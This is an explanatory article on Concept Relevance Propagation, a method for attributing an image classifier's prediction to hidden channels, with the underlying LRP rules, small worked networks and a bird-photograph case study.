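# Concept Relevance Propagation: explaining single predictions by the concepts a network used

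## Heatmaps, hidden channels and relevance propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It traces the network's score for one answer back through chosen parts of the network to show which learned features counted towards the answer, by how much, and where in the input they were. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They worked mostly with networks that classify photographs. CRP extends an older technique, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), and takes nearly all of its arithmetic from it.

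### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer of a convolutional network holds a set of small filters, which are blocks of weights a few pixels high and wide. The network applies each filter at every position of the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the matching weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. This is usually the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The result at one position is an activation, and the grid of activations that one filter produces over the whole image is a channel. If a filter's weights match a vertical edge, its channel has large values wherever the image contains vertical edges.

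A layer has dozens or hundreds of channels. The next layer works the same way, but its filters take in the channels of the layer below instead of the three colours. An activation deep in the network therefore depends on a wide patch of the image. The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. These layers turn the last activations into one score per class ("dog", "cat"), and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

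Nobody chooses in advance what each channel responds to. Training adjusts all the weights at once until the right classes get high scores, and the channels come to respond to whatever helps produce those scores. Even so, researchers who inspect channels often find that they respond to something a person can name. Achtibat and colleagues cite work in which neurons near the input respond to edges and textures, and those near the output to objects or more abstract things. They call such a nameable property a concept. CRP relies heavily on the idea that channels encode concepts, which is a simplification. Achtibat and colleagues also write that sets of channels generally encode a concept together, and that nothing guarantees a network's concepts will match those people use.

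### What a heatmap shows, and the trouble with birds

A class score carries no reasons with it. A heatmap spreads the score over the image by giving each pixel a number for how much it counted. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wrote the aim as a sum:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) \approx \sum_d R_d$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the score for image $\mathbf{x}$ and $R_d$ is the relevance of pixel $d$. Positive relevance counts in favour of the class and negative relevance against it. Heatmaps commonly show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue, as *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does for tissue images.

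Heatmaps work especially well for handwritten digits. Bach and colleagues computed a network's heatmap for the class "6" on an image of a 2. The lower part of the digit had strongly positive relevance because it resembles a 6, while the upper part had strongly negative relevance because a 2 has an arc there and a 6 does not. The negative relevance outweighed the positive, and the score for "6" was below zero. A person can understand the decision from this heatmap because each location in an image of pen strokes contains little information beyond whether it has ink.

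Heatmaps of photographs are harder to interpret. Achtibat and colleagues show the heatmap for a photograph that their network classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The most relevant region is the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmap doesn't show whether the stripe's colour or shape mattered, or both, and it doesn't show how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Comparing it with heatmaps of other birds does not help, because those almost always mark the head or upper body too. The network presumably tells species apart by colours, textures and shapes in those regions, but the viewer has to guess which ones it used.

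### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Bach and colleagues published LRP in 2015 as a way to compute heatmaps for classifiers that somebody has already trained. It needs no retraining and no labels for individual pixels. The method reuses the quantities that the network computed on its way from the image to the score. For input $i$ and output $j$ of a layer, these are

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}, \qquad a_j = \sigma(z_j)$$

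where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ (one position in one channel), $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two neurons, and $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron $i$ added to the sum at neuron $j$.

The backward pass starts at the output. The chosen class gets its own score as its relevance, and every other class gets zero. From then on each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

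$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the layer above, so it gets a share from each of them, and its relevance is the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 10 and its three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −1, which sum to 5. The inputs then get relevance 8, 4 and −2. The third input's relevance is negative because it reduced the sum. The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels, where, as in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the relevance of the three colour values is combined into one number per pixel.

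The rule omits the non-linear function $\sigma$ because it acts on one neuron at a time, so relevance passes through it undivided and unchanged. Bach and colleagues argue that the contributions remain a sensible measure as long as $\sigma$ is monotonic and maps zero to zero, as ReLU does. LRP does not require a differentiable function. An explanation takes one forward and one backward pass, which *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) calls LRP's main advantage for models with very many inputs.

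In the example above the three shares add up to 10, the relevance that the neuron had to give away. This is no accident of the numbers. Summing the relevance of a whole lower layer gives

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{\sum_i z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

The second step only changes the order of summation, and the third holds because the contributions to $j$ add up to $z_j$. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer, and the pixel scores sum to the class score. This property is called conservation. It puts relevance in the same units as the class score, so a pixel with relevance 0.3 accounts for 0.3 points of that score.

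The proof has a condition that is easy to miss. If neuron $j$ also has a bias $b_j$, then $z_j$ is larger or smaller than the sum of the contributions, and Bach and colleagues show that the inputs together get only

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right)$$

The bias absorbs the difference, or adds it if the second term is negative. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent survey of such methods, lists conservation as a property of LRP by construction. Conservation is exact for a network without biases, or for a rule that leaves them out of the denominator, and approximate otherwise.

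Conservation is also a weak test of an explanation's quality. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which they divide a linear classifier's score among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. The total is conserved, but every input gets the same sign as the score, so none can count as evidence against the classifier's decision. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. The proportional rule is one of these, and they justify it by its similarity to the forward pass.

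### Why different layers get different rules

The basic rule has a practical defect as well. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the division blows up. A neuron with relevance 1 and contributions of 4 and −3.9 would hand down 40 and −39. The sum is still 1, and the two numbers are useless. The epsilon rule, already in the 2015 paper, moves the denominator away from zero:

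$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the same neuron passes down 20 and −19.5. These values are less extreme, but the stabiliser absorbs half of the neuron's relevance. A very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it. Practitioners choose the value by judgement. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 and describes it as relatively large, while the tissue study used 1 in its last layer.

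In ReLU networks the epsilon rule comes out very close to a much simpler recipe, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the score (the rate at which the score changes with that input). That is a problem in deep networks, where gradients become erratic from one input to the next. Heatmaps made with the epsilon rule alone inherit the noise. For convolutional layers, Achtibat and colleagues therefore use the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions altogether:

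$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{(z_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (z_{i'j})^+}\, R_j, \qquad (t)^+ = \max(0, t)$$

The neuron with contributions 4, 2 and −1 and relevance 10 now gives its inputs 6.7, 3.3 and 0. Contributions can no longer cancel in the denominator, but the third input gets no relevance even though it lowered the activation. The more general alpha-beta rule keeps both positive and negative contributions and weights them separately. The best weights depend on the network. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a setting that retains negative contributions did well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but the setting that ignores them was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

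For the first convolutional layer, next to the pixels, there is the flat rule. It ignores weights and activations and gives each of the $n$ inputs of a neuron an equal share:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n}\, R_j$$

The flat rule smooths the heatmap and makes it independent of how the pixel values were scaled before they entered the network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes the rule as a way to control resolution, since the heatmap becomes coarser as more of the lowest layers use it.

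Achtibat and colleagues combine the three rules, using epsilon in the fully connected layers, z-plus in the convolutional layers and flat in the first convolutional layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports empirical evidence that such composites give heatmaps more faithful to the model's behaviour than any single rule does. But z-plus and flat never assign negative shares, so if the starting score is positive, any negative values in the final heatmap must come from the fully connected layers. The flat rule also gives a share to pixels with a weight of zero, even though they cannot have affected anything.

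LRP's results also depend on how the network's layers are arranged, so two networks that compute exactly the same function can yield different heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues therefore rewrite the network in a standard form before applying LRP, for instance by merging batch normalisation (a rescaling step found in many networks) into a neighbouring layer. An LRP heatmap explains the prediction under a particular set of rules, and CRP depends on those rules just as much.

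### Where the detail gets lost

LRP's arithmetic also explains the problem with the bird heatmaps. A pixel's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. If one channel responds to red patches and another to dark round spots, both may send relevance to the bird's head, and the heatmap shows only their sum. Where one amount is positive and the other negative, they partly cancel, so a region can look unimportant even though both channels contributed relevance to it.

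Users of LRP already avoid this kind of mixing at the output. They set all class scores but one to zero before starting, because a backward pass from every class at once would produce a heatmap that isn't specific to any class. Mixing still occurs in the hidden layers, even though the backward pass computes a separate relevance for every hidden neuron before it reaches the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues observe that most earlier work treated these numbers as a by-product, although a few researchers used them to improve or prune networks, or to find systematic errors. The numbers were neglected because knowing that channel 187 had high relevance is of little use without knowing what channel 187 encodes.

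### Local and global explanation

LRP belongs to a family of local methods, which explain one prediction at a time. Three of its rivals come up repeatedly in comparisons with CRP:

- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the class score over a series of images that runs from a neutral baseline to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
- SHAP estimates the average change in the score when a feature is added to different combinations of the other features, a quantity known in game theory as the Shapley value.
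- Grad-CAM adds up the channels of a late convolutional layer, weighted by the gradient of the class score with respect to each, into one coarse heatmap.

They differ in how much computation they need and how sharp their maps are. SHAP needs many runs of the network on altered inputs, and Grad-CAM is limited to the coarse grid of the layer it starts from. In their usual form, all three produce one map per class, as LRP does, which leaves the question about the red stripe unanswered.

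Global methods instead describe what a network has learned in general. The oldest and most widely used is Activation Maximization (ActMax), which looks for the images that activate a channel most strongly. Some researchers synthesise these images by adjusting the pixels step by step to make the activation as high as possible, and others pick them from an existing dataset. If the top images for a channel all contain fur, a person will conclude that the channel encodes fur. Synthesis can produce patterns that activate a channel strongly but mean nothing to a person, and much of the research on synthesis has tried to prevent this.

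Network Dissection replaces the human judgement with labels. It uses a dataset in which people have outlined objects, parts and textures pixel by pixel. It enlarges a channel's activation grid to the size of the image and measures how well the strongly active area matches each outlined concept. In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the user defines a concept by collecting examples of it, such as images of stripes, along with a set of other images. A linear classifier finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets. TCAV then measures how sensitive a class score is to a small step in that direction.

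Both need labelled data and can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Achtibat and colleagues rightly see a risk of confirmation bias, since a network may well rely on something that no annotator would think to outline. They also object that ActMax and Network Dissection characterise a channel without connecting it to any particular prediction. TCAV can produce a sensitivity for a single image, but this measures how the score would change with slightly more of the concept, not how much of the score the concept supplied. In very deep networks, noisy gradients also make the sensitivity unstable.

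By the late 2010s, researchers had heatmaps that showed where the evidence in an image was but not what it was, and catalogues of channels that weren't linked to any given image. Several groups tried to combine the two. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan and colleagues made an early and well-known attempt in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article that opens with their complaint that interpretability techniques are normally studied in isolation. They combined pictures of what hidden neurons encode with attribution, and showed both where hidden features lay in an image and how the features interacted. Achtibat and colleagues credit this work as an informal proof of concept, but note that it treated the path between hidden layer and input as linear, which may not be accurate, and relied on ActMax alone to depict the concepts.

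In 2021, Jessica Schrouff and colleagues combined TCAV with Integrated Gradients to measure how much a concept contributes to a prediction, instead of how sensitive the prediction is to the concept. Their method still required labelled concepts and, as far as Achtibat and colleagues could tell, did not locate them in the image. ProtoPNet, a network design from 2019, compares parts of an image with learned prototypes and can show which parts match, but it requires a special architecture and training procedure, so it can't be used on the many ordinary networks already in use.

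*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* had already briefly discussed using LRP's backward pass as a filter that keeps only the relevance flowing through chosen neurons. Achtibat and colleagues developed this idea into a general method, CRP, by masking hidden channels the way LRP users already masked unwanted classes. They paired it with Relevance Maximization, a new way of choosing example images, to give the selected channels a recognisable meaning. Their preprint appeared in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2023.

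## The conditional backward pass, worked on a three-pixel network

An LRP heatmap for one class already involves a mask, since the user sets every other class score to zero before the backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues write this starting point, for class $y$, as

$$R_j^L(\mathbf{x}|y) = \delta_{jy}\, f_j^L(\mathbf{x})$$

Here $f_j^L(\mathbf{x})$ is the score of output neuron $j$ in the last layer $L$. The Kronecker delta $\delta_{jy}$ equals 1 when $j$ and $y$ are the same neuron and 0 otherwise. CRP also applies this multiplication by ones and zeros to hidden channels.

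### The masked rule

Let $\theta_l$ be the list of neurons that the user selects in hidden layer $l$, and $\theta$ the conditions already in force in the layers above it. CRP then changes the LRP rule to

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, m_j\, R_j, \qquad m_j = \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that reaches neuron $j$ under the conditions $\theta$, and the fraction is LRP's proportional share. The mask $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is on the list and 0 if it isn't, so a listed neuron passes on its relevance exactly as in LRP and every other neuron in that layer passes on nothing. A program can do this by multiplying the relevance values by a grid of ones and zeros partway through an ordinary backward pass. The mask doesn't change the fraction, so it works equally well with the epsilon, z-plus and flat rules.

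The forward pass also stays the same. A masked channel still contributes to the class score and to the denominators in the layers above. Masking only blocks the relevance the channel would have passed down, so it differs from switching the channel off and running the network again.

In a convolutional layer each neuron has a position $(p,q)$ as well as a channel $j$, and the mask depends only on the channel:

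$$R_{i \leftarrow (p,q,j)} = \frac{z_{i(p,q,j)}}{z_{(p,q,j)}}\, m_j\, R_{(p,q,j)}$$

Selecting a channel therefore keeps its neurons at all positions, each with the relevance it received from above. This is justified because a filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so all the neurons in a channel measure the same feature. A layer of 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid has 100,352 neurons but only 512 channels to choose from. The user chooses which feature to follow, and the computation determines the positions. A fully connected layer has no positions, so each neuron counts as its own channel.

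### Combining conditions

Achtibat and colleagues write a condition set as, for example, $\theta = \{L: \{\text{dog}\},\ l: \{\text{fur}\}\}$, where the words stand for index numbers. $R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta)$ is the relevance that neuron or pixel $i$ receives under these conditions. The rule works the same way whether or not the selected channel encodes fur, so if the label is wrong, the heatmap will be correct for the channel but misleading about the concept.

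By convention, a layer with no listed channels lets all relevance through, so CRP with a class as its only condition is the same as LRP. Several channels listed in one layer act as a logical OR, since relevance may pass through any of them. Conditions in different layers act as a logical AND, because relevance has to get through every mask on its way down. The example above keeps only relevance that started at the "dog" output and passed through the "fur" channel.

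The analogy with logic is useful but loose. The OR adds signed numbers, so two selected channels can cancel each other. The AND keeps only the relevance that flows through both selected channels, which is different from the overlap of their separate heatmaps. If a channel in a high layer and a channel in a low layer both mark a dog's eye but hardly any relevance flows from one to the other, the combined condition gives an almost empty map.

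### Three pixels and two channels

Take an image of three pixels with the values 2, 1 and 1. The network has no biases, and its two hidden channels have a single position each:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad h_2 = x_2 + x_3 = 2, \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2 = 8$$

Both hidden values are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. Call this network A.

The backward pass starts with the score of 8. Channel $h_1$ contributed $2 \times 3 = 6$ to it and $h_2$ contributed 2, so these are their relevances. With a condition on $h_1$, only the 6 continues. Pixel 1 supplied two thirds of $h_1$ and pixel 2 supplied one third, so the conditional map is $(4, 2, 0)$. With a condition on $h_2$, only the 2 continues, and pixels 2 and 3 share it equally, giving $(0, 1, 1)$. The two maps add up to $(4, 3, 1)$, which is the plain LRP map, because without a mask plain LRP propagates the relevance of both channels.

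In the LRP map, pixel 2 has a relevance of 3. The conditional maps show that 2 of this came through $h_1$ and 1 through $h_2$, a split that can't be determined from the total alone.

Now build a network B with different hidden channels:

$$h_1 = x_1 = 2, \qquad h_2 = 3x_2 + x_3 = 4, \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2 = 8$$

The score is again 8, but each channel contributes 4. The conditional maps are $(4, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 3, 1)$, which again sum to $(4, 3, 1)$. The two networks therefore have the same heatmap, even though the channels split the score 6 to 2 in network A and evenly in network B. Both channels use pixel 2 in network A, but they share no pixels in network B.

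For any image without negative pixel values, A and B both compute $2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$, so no experiment that only varies such images and records the score could distinguish them. They differ in the hidden layer, where CRP measures relevance. A CRP result therefore describes how a particular network computes its answer, and another network that gives identical answers may compute them differently.

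The pixel map also loses information when channels disagree. Network C adds a third channel to network A, $h_3 = x_3 = 1$, whose output weight of −1 counts against the class. The score falls to 7, and the channels have relevances of 6, 2 and −1.

| Network | Score | Channel relevances | Conditional maps | LRP map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6, 2 | (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) | (4, 3, 1) |
| B | 8 | 4, 4 | (4, 0, 0), (0, 3, 1) | (4, 3, 1) |
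| C | 7 | 6, 2, −1 | (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, −1) | (4, 3, 0) |

Pixel 3 now has zero relevance, as empty background would, although two channels use it. The zero is correct because the score in network C is $2x_1 + 3x_2$, so changing pixel 3 doesn't affect it. But someone who used the LRP map to check whether any channel uses pixel 3 would wrongly conclude that none does. Selecting $h_2$ and $h_3$ together gives the joint map $(0, 1, 0)$, in which pixel 3 again has zero relevance, so grouping channels can hide what single-channel maps show.

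The propagation rules determine whether such cancellation can occur. If the output layer used z-plus, $h_3$ would get no relevance, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would get 5.25 and 1.75 of the 7 points, and pixel 3 would end up with 0.875. Nothing would cancel, and the result would not show that any channel had counted against the class. The combination of rules that Achtibat and colleagues use for photographs allows cancellation, because z-plus carries any negative relevance from the fully connected layers towards the pixels with its sign intact.

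### Why the conditional maps add up

The sums in the table come out as they do because the backward pass is linear in relevance. After the forward pass, every activation and every ratio $z_{ij}/z_j$ is a known constant. Each backward step only multiplies relevances by these ratios and adds the results.

Write $\mathbf{R}^l$ for the list of all relevances in layer $l$, and $M$ for the matrix that combines all the steps from that layer down to the pixels. Selecting channel $c$ means multiplying $\mathbf{R}^l$ by a diagonal matrix $D_c$ with ones for the neurons of that channel and zeros elsewhere. Every neuron belongs to exactly one channel, so these matrices add up to the identity, and

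$$\sum_c M D_c \mathbf{R}^l = M \Big( \sum_c D_c \Big) \mathbf{R}^l = M \mathbf{R}^l$$

The left side is the sum of all conditional maps for the layer, and the right side is the LRP map. The argument works for any layer, so one heatmap has as many complete decompositions as the network has hidden layers, and none is uniquely correct. Achtibat and colleagues say they picked layers from the upper, middle and lower parts of their networks arbitrarily, for illustration.

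In a network with skip connections, an activation can bypass a few layers and rejoin the network later, and its relevance bypasses the same layers in the backward pass. The conditional maps for a bypassed layer then add up to less than the full heatmap, unless we count the bypass as an extra set of channels.

The proof does not use conservation, so the maps still add up to the LRP map with biases, with a large epsilon, or with any other rule that uses fixed shares. But biases and epsilon make the total relevance differ from the class score.

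Suppose $h_1$ in network A has a bias of 1. This raises $h_1$ to 4 and the score to 10, and the channel relevances become 8 and 2. Pixel 1 supplied half of $h_1$ and pixel 2 a quarter, so of its 8 points of relevance they get 4 and 2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 2. The conditional maps are still $(4, 2, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, and they still add up to the LRP map, which now accounts for only 8 of the score's 10 points. The relevance of $h_1$ is 8 in the hidden layer but 6 in the pixels, so anyone who reports a channel's relevance in a real network should also say in which layer they measured it.

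Epsilon removes a larger share of relevance from less active channels. With a large epsilon of 1 in the lower layer of network A, $h_1$ passes on 4.5 of its 6 points and $h_2$ passes on 1.33 of its 2, so the more active $h_1$ loses a quarter and $h_2$ loses a third. The ratio between the two channels rises from 3:1 in the hidden layer to about 3.4:1 in the pixels. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that a large epsilon damps whatever passes through neurons with small sums before the non-linear function.

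### The simplest rule as a masked gradient

The resemblance between LRP and input times gradient is exact for the basic rule in a ReLU network. The proof goes down one layer at a time. Let $g_j$ be the rate at which the score changes with activation $a_j$, and suppose that $R_j = a_j g_j$ already holds in the upper layer. A ReLU neuron that fires has $a_j = z_j$, so the two cancel:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j = a_i g_i$$

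The sum runs over the neurons that fire. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on and no gradient flows through it, so leaving it out changes nothing. The identity holds at the output, where relevance is the score, and therefore at every layer down to the pixels.

A CRP mask sets some of the $g_j$ to zero in the selected layer. What remains is the part of the gradient that runs through the chosen channels:

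$$R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta) = x_i \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \sum_{p,q} \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial a_{(p,q,c)}}\, \frac{\partial a_{(p,q,c)}}{\partial x_i}$$

In network A, the gradient through $h_1$ is $(2, 2, 0)$. Multiplying it by the pixel values $(2, 1, 1)$ gives $(4, 2, 0)$, the same map as before.

The identity still holds for layers with biases, as long as the biases stay in the denominator $z_j$. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this result and recommends the gradient version because it contains no division and so needs no epsilon.

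Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more general version. For any non-linear function $\sigma$, the epsilon rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the slope of $\sigma$. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. The sigmoid equals one half at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. With sigmoid networks, the rule failed to give meaningful attributions for handwritten digits. CRP with the epsilon rule would fail in the same way, because masking does not change the ratios.

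The gradient form also shows that a channel with zero activation has zero relevance, whatever its weight, because this kind of relevance measures contributions relative to zero. The method therefore misses evidence from absent features. If a network recognises a plain shirt partly because its stripe channel is inactive, that channel will not appear in the explanation.

For the layer combinations used on photographs, the identity holds only in the upper part of the network. Where the fully connected layers use a small epsilon, the relevance of a channel just below them is close to its activation times its gradient, summed over all positions, so those channels could be ranked without CRP. Further down, where the layers use z-plus, relevance diverges from this product.

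### Totals and regions

A conditional map has one number per pixel, and often the user wants one number per channel. Achtibat and colleagues simply add up the relevance:

$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta)$$

The sum can be taken over the pixels or over any layer that relevance reaches after passing all the masks. To rank the channels, it is enough to run one ordinary LRP pass and add up the hidden relevances within each channel. Separate masked passes are needed only to produce heatmaps for the interesting channels.

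For a part of the image, the sum covers only the set of positions $\mathcal{I}$ in that region:

$$R_{\mathcal{I}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta)$$

In network A, $h_1$ has three times the relevance of $h_2$ over the whole image. In the region containing pixels 2 and 3, each channel has a relevance of 2. The most relevant channel for a prediction need not be the most relevant one for a particular region.

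Totals can also correct an impression that heatmaps give, because colour shows relevance per pixel and a large faint area can have more total relevance than a small bright one. Achtibat and colleagues show a photograph that their network classified as a dog, with separate maps for channels they call "fur", "eye" and "snout". The fur channel has more total relevance than the eye channel, but its relevance spreads over much of the animal, while the eye channel's relevance falls on a few pixels, which appear bright red. The snout channel also puts relevance on the eye. The eye therefore stands out in the ordinary heatmap, and a viewer would probably name it as the main reason for the prediction.

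A channel may have positive relevance in one part of the image and negative relevance in another, so its total may be close to zero even though it mattered in both places. It is therefore best to read the map and the total together.

The same bookkeeping can connect two hidden layers. For a channel $j$ and a channel $i$ in the layer below it, adding up the relevance that passes from one to the other over all their positions gives

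$$F_{ij} = \sum_{p,q} \sum_{u,v} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}$$

where $(p,q)$ are positions in the upper layer and $(u,v)$ positions in the lower one. Sorting the lower channels by this number shows what the upper channel was made of in this particular image.

### Relevance as a measure over paths

Achtibat and colleagues define CRP as a procedure in which the user masks certain neurons and sends relevance down through the network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, June 2026) defines the quantity that this procedure computes. Its basic unit is a walk, a path through the network with one neuron in each layer. The relevance of a walk is the relevance of its output neuron multiplied by the share that each neuron on the walk passes to the next, scaled so that the relevances of all walks sum to 1.

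In network A, four walks carry relevance. Divided by the score of 8, they are:

- pixel 1 through $h_1$, with 4/8
- pixel 2 through $h_1$, with 2/8
- pixel 2 through $h_2$, with 1/8
- pixel 3 through $h_2$, with 1/8

Xiong and colleagues call the sum over all walks through a given set of neurons their joint relevance, by analogy with joint probability. With $n^{(0)}$ for a pixel, $n^{(l)}$ for a hidden neuron and $n^{(L)}$ for an output, an ordinary LRP heatmap consists of the values $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(L)})$, the relevance of a hidden neuron is $R(n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$, and a CRP heatmap consists of the values $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$. The CRP heatmap for a whole channel sums these values over the channel's neurons. The additivity of conditional maps then corresponds to marginalization in probability theory, where summing a joint quantity over all values of one variable removes that variable.

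This notation exposes an awkward bit of vocabulary. In the sense of probability theory, a conditional heatmap isn't conditional. Xiong and colleagues define conditional relevance as a ratio:

$$R(n^{(0)} | n^{(l)}) = \frac{R(n^{(0)}, n^{(l)})}{R(n^{(l)})}$$

For $h_1$ in network A this gives $(2/3, 1/3, 0)$, and for $h_2$ it gives $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$. Both add up to 1, so they no longer show that $h_1$ counted three times as much as $h_2$. CRP heatmaps are joint relevances and keep that difference. Viewers can compare the strength of the channels by eye if the maps share a colour scale, but not if the software stretches each map to its own maximum.

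The ratio also works in the other direction. Two thirds of pixel 2's relevance came through $h_1$, since $(2/8)/(3/8) = 2/3$.

The parallel with probability has limits because relevance can be negative. In network C the channels have relevances 6/7, 2/7 and −1/7, so the two that favour the class add up to more than 1. Computing the share of pixel 3's relevance that came through $h_2$ would require dividing by zero, and Xiong and colleagues define that share as zero. The joint relevances, 1/7 through $h_2$ and −1/7 through $h_3$, still show that the two contributions cancel. Adding a condition never raises a joint probability, but here conditioning on $h_2$ raises the relevance of pixel 3 from 0 to 1/7.

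Normalisation also changes how biases are handled. Xiong and colleagues leave out bias terms and rescale the shares at every neuron so that they add up to 1. In the version of network A with a bias, the two points that the bias absorbed now go to pixels 1 and 2. The map before scaling becomes $(5.33, 3.67, 1)$, which adds up to the whole score of 10. Conservation holds because the rule assigns the bias's contribution to the pixels. Whether this is better than leaving the map two points short of the score is a matter of taste.

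Xiong and colleagues claim that normalising makes relevances in different layers comparable. They tested this on a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, using artificial sequences in which only step 80 of 100 determined the class. Normalised relevance was clearly highest at step 80. Unnormalised relevance grew rapidly towards the early steps, but the rule used there increased the total by half at every step, which multiplies it more than three thousand times over twenty steps. The z-plus rule doesn't increase the total in this way, so the result shows the danger of badly chosen rules and hardly counts against CRP as people normally use it.

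The framework is more useful for questions about several hidden layers at once. With CRP, a user would typically pick the most relevant channel in a high layer, then look for the lower channel that contributed most to it. Xiong and colleagues point out that this greedy search can miss the strongest combination. Suppose one upper channel has a relevance of 6 and draws 2 from each of three lower channels, while another has a relevance of 5 and draws 4 from a single lower channel. The greedy search picks the upper channel with 6 and finds a pair with a relevance of 2, missing the pair with a relevance of 4.

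To check whether joint relevance reflects real interactions, they removed neurons and recorded the score. For two groups of neurons $S_1$ and $S_2$ in different layers, they computed

$$C = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_1) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_2) + f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_1, S_2)$$

where the backslash marks the neurons they took out. If removing either group costs 3 points and removing both costs 4, then $C$ is 2, the part of the score that depended on both. On a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between joint relevance and $C$ was 0.95 for pairs of hidden neurons. They repeated the test with pairs of channels in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with sixteen layers of weights, on 100 photographs. The correlation there was 0.53, against 0.04 for an occlusion score, which is the drop in output when both channels are missing, and practically zero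 for the sum of the two channels' separate LRP relevances.

The last comparison makes the new method look better than it is, because adding two separate relevances ignores whether any relevance flows between the channels. When Xiong and colleagues grouped the activations of VGG-16 into eight clusters per layer, the margin was much smaller: joint relevance scored 0.40, occlusion 0.34 and the LRP sum 0.33.

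## One bird photograph explained channel by channel

Achtibat and colleagues demonstrate CRP on the Northern Flicker photograph, whose plain heatmap highlights the head, the eye and the red stripe. Their network, a ResNet-34, has 34 layers of weights and many skip connections. They trained it to distinguish 200 bird species, and it classifies 76% of the test photographs correctly.

Achtibat and colleagues first choose a layer with 256 channels from the third of the network's four stages. They rank these channels by their total relevance for the "Northern Flicker" score and compute a conditional heatmap for each one near the top. Finally, they add reference images for each of these channels, which are pictures where the same channel contributed strongly to a prediction.

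### Dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes

Interpreting a channel requires both its heatmap and its reference images. If the reference images have little in common except a red spot, red spots are the best guess at the channel's concept, and the heatmap shows where the network found red in the flicker photograph. Achtibat and colleagues used this approach to interpret the relevant channels as dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes.

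The channel for dots ranked first, so the dotted texture of the plumage was the most relevant feature for this prediction. Someone looking only at the plain heatmap would have named the eye or the red stripe, probably because a texture, like the fur in the dog photograph, spreads its relevance thinly. The analysis also found that the network used red in the bird's tail, which nobody could have seen from the plain heatmap. A channel for red spots supplied some of the score, which partly answers whether the stripe's colour mattered.

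This analysis does not prove that the flicker would lose its label without its dots, because CRP divides up the score the network produced and never tests what happens when the dots are removed. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales (2026) objects that existing concept-based methods either establish no causal link between concepts and predictions or do so only for single concepts, and proposes erasing concepts and listing the smallest sets on which the outcome depends. For the flicker, it is safe to conclude that the dots channel contributed more to the score than any other channel in this layer, under the LRP rules in use.

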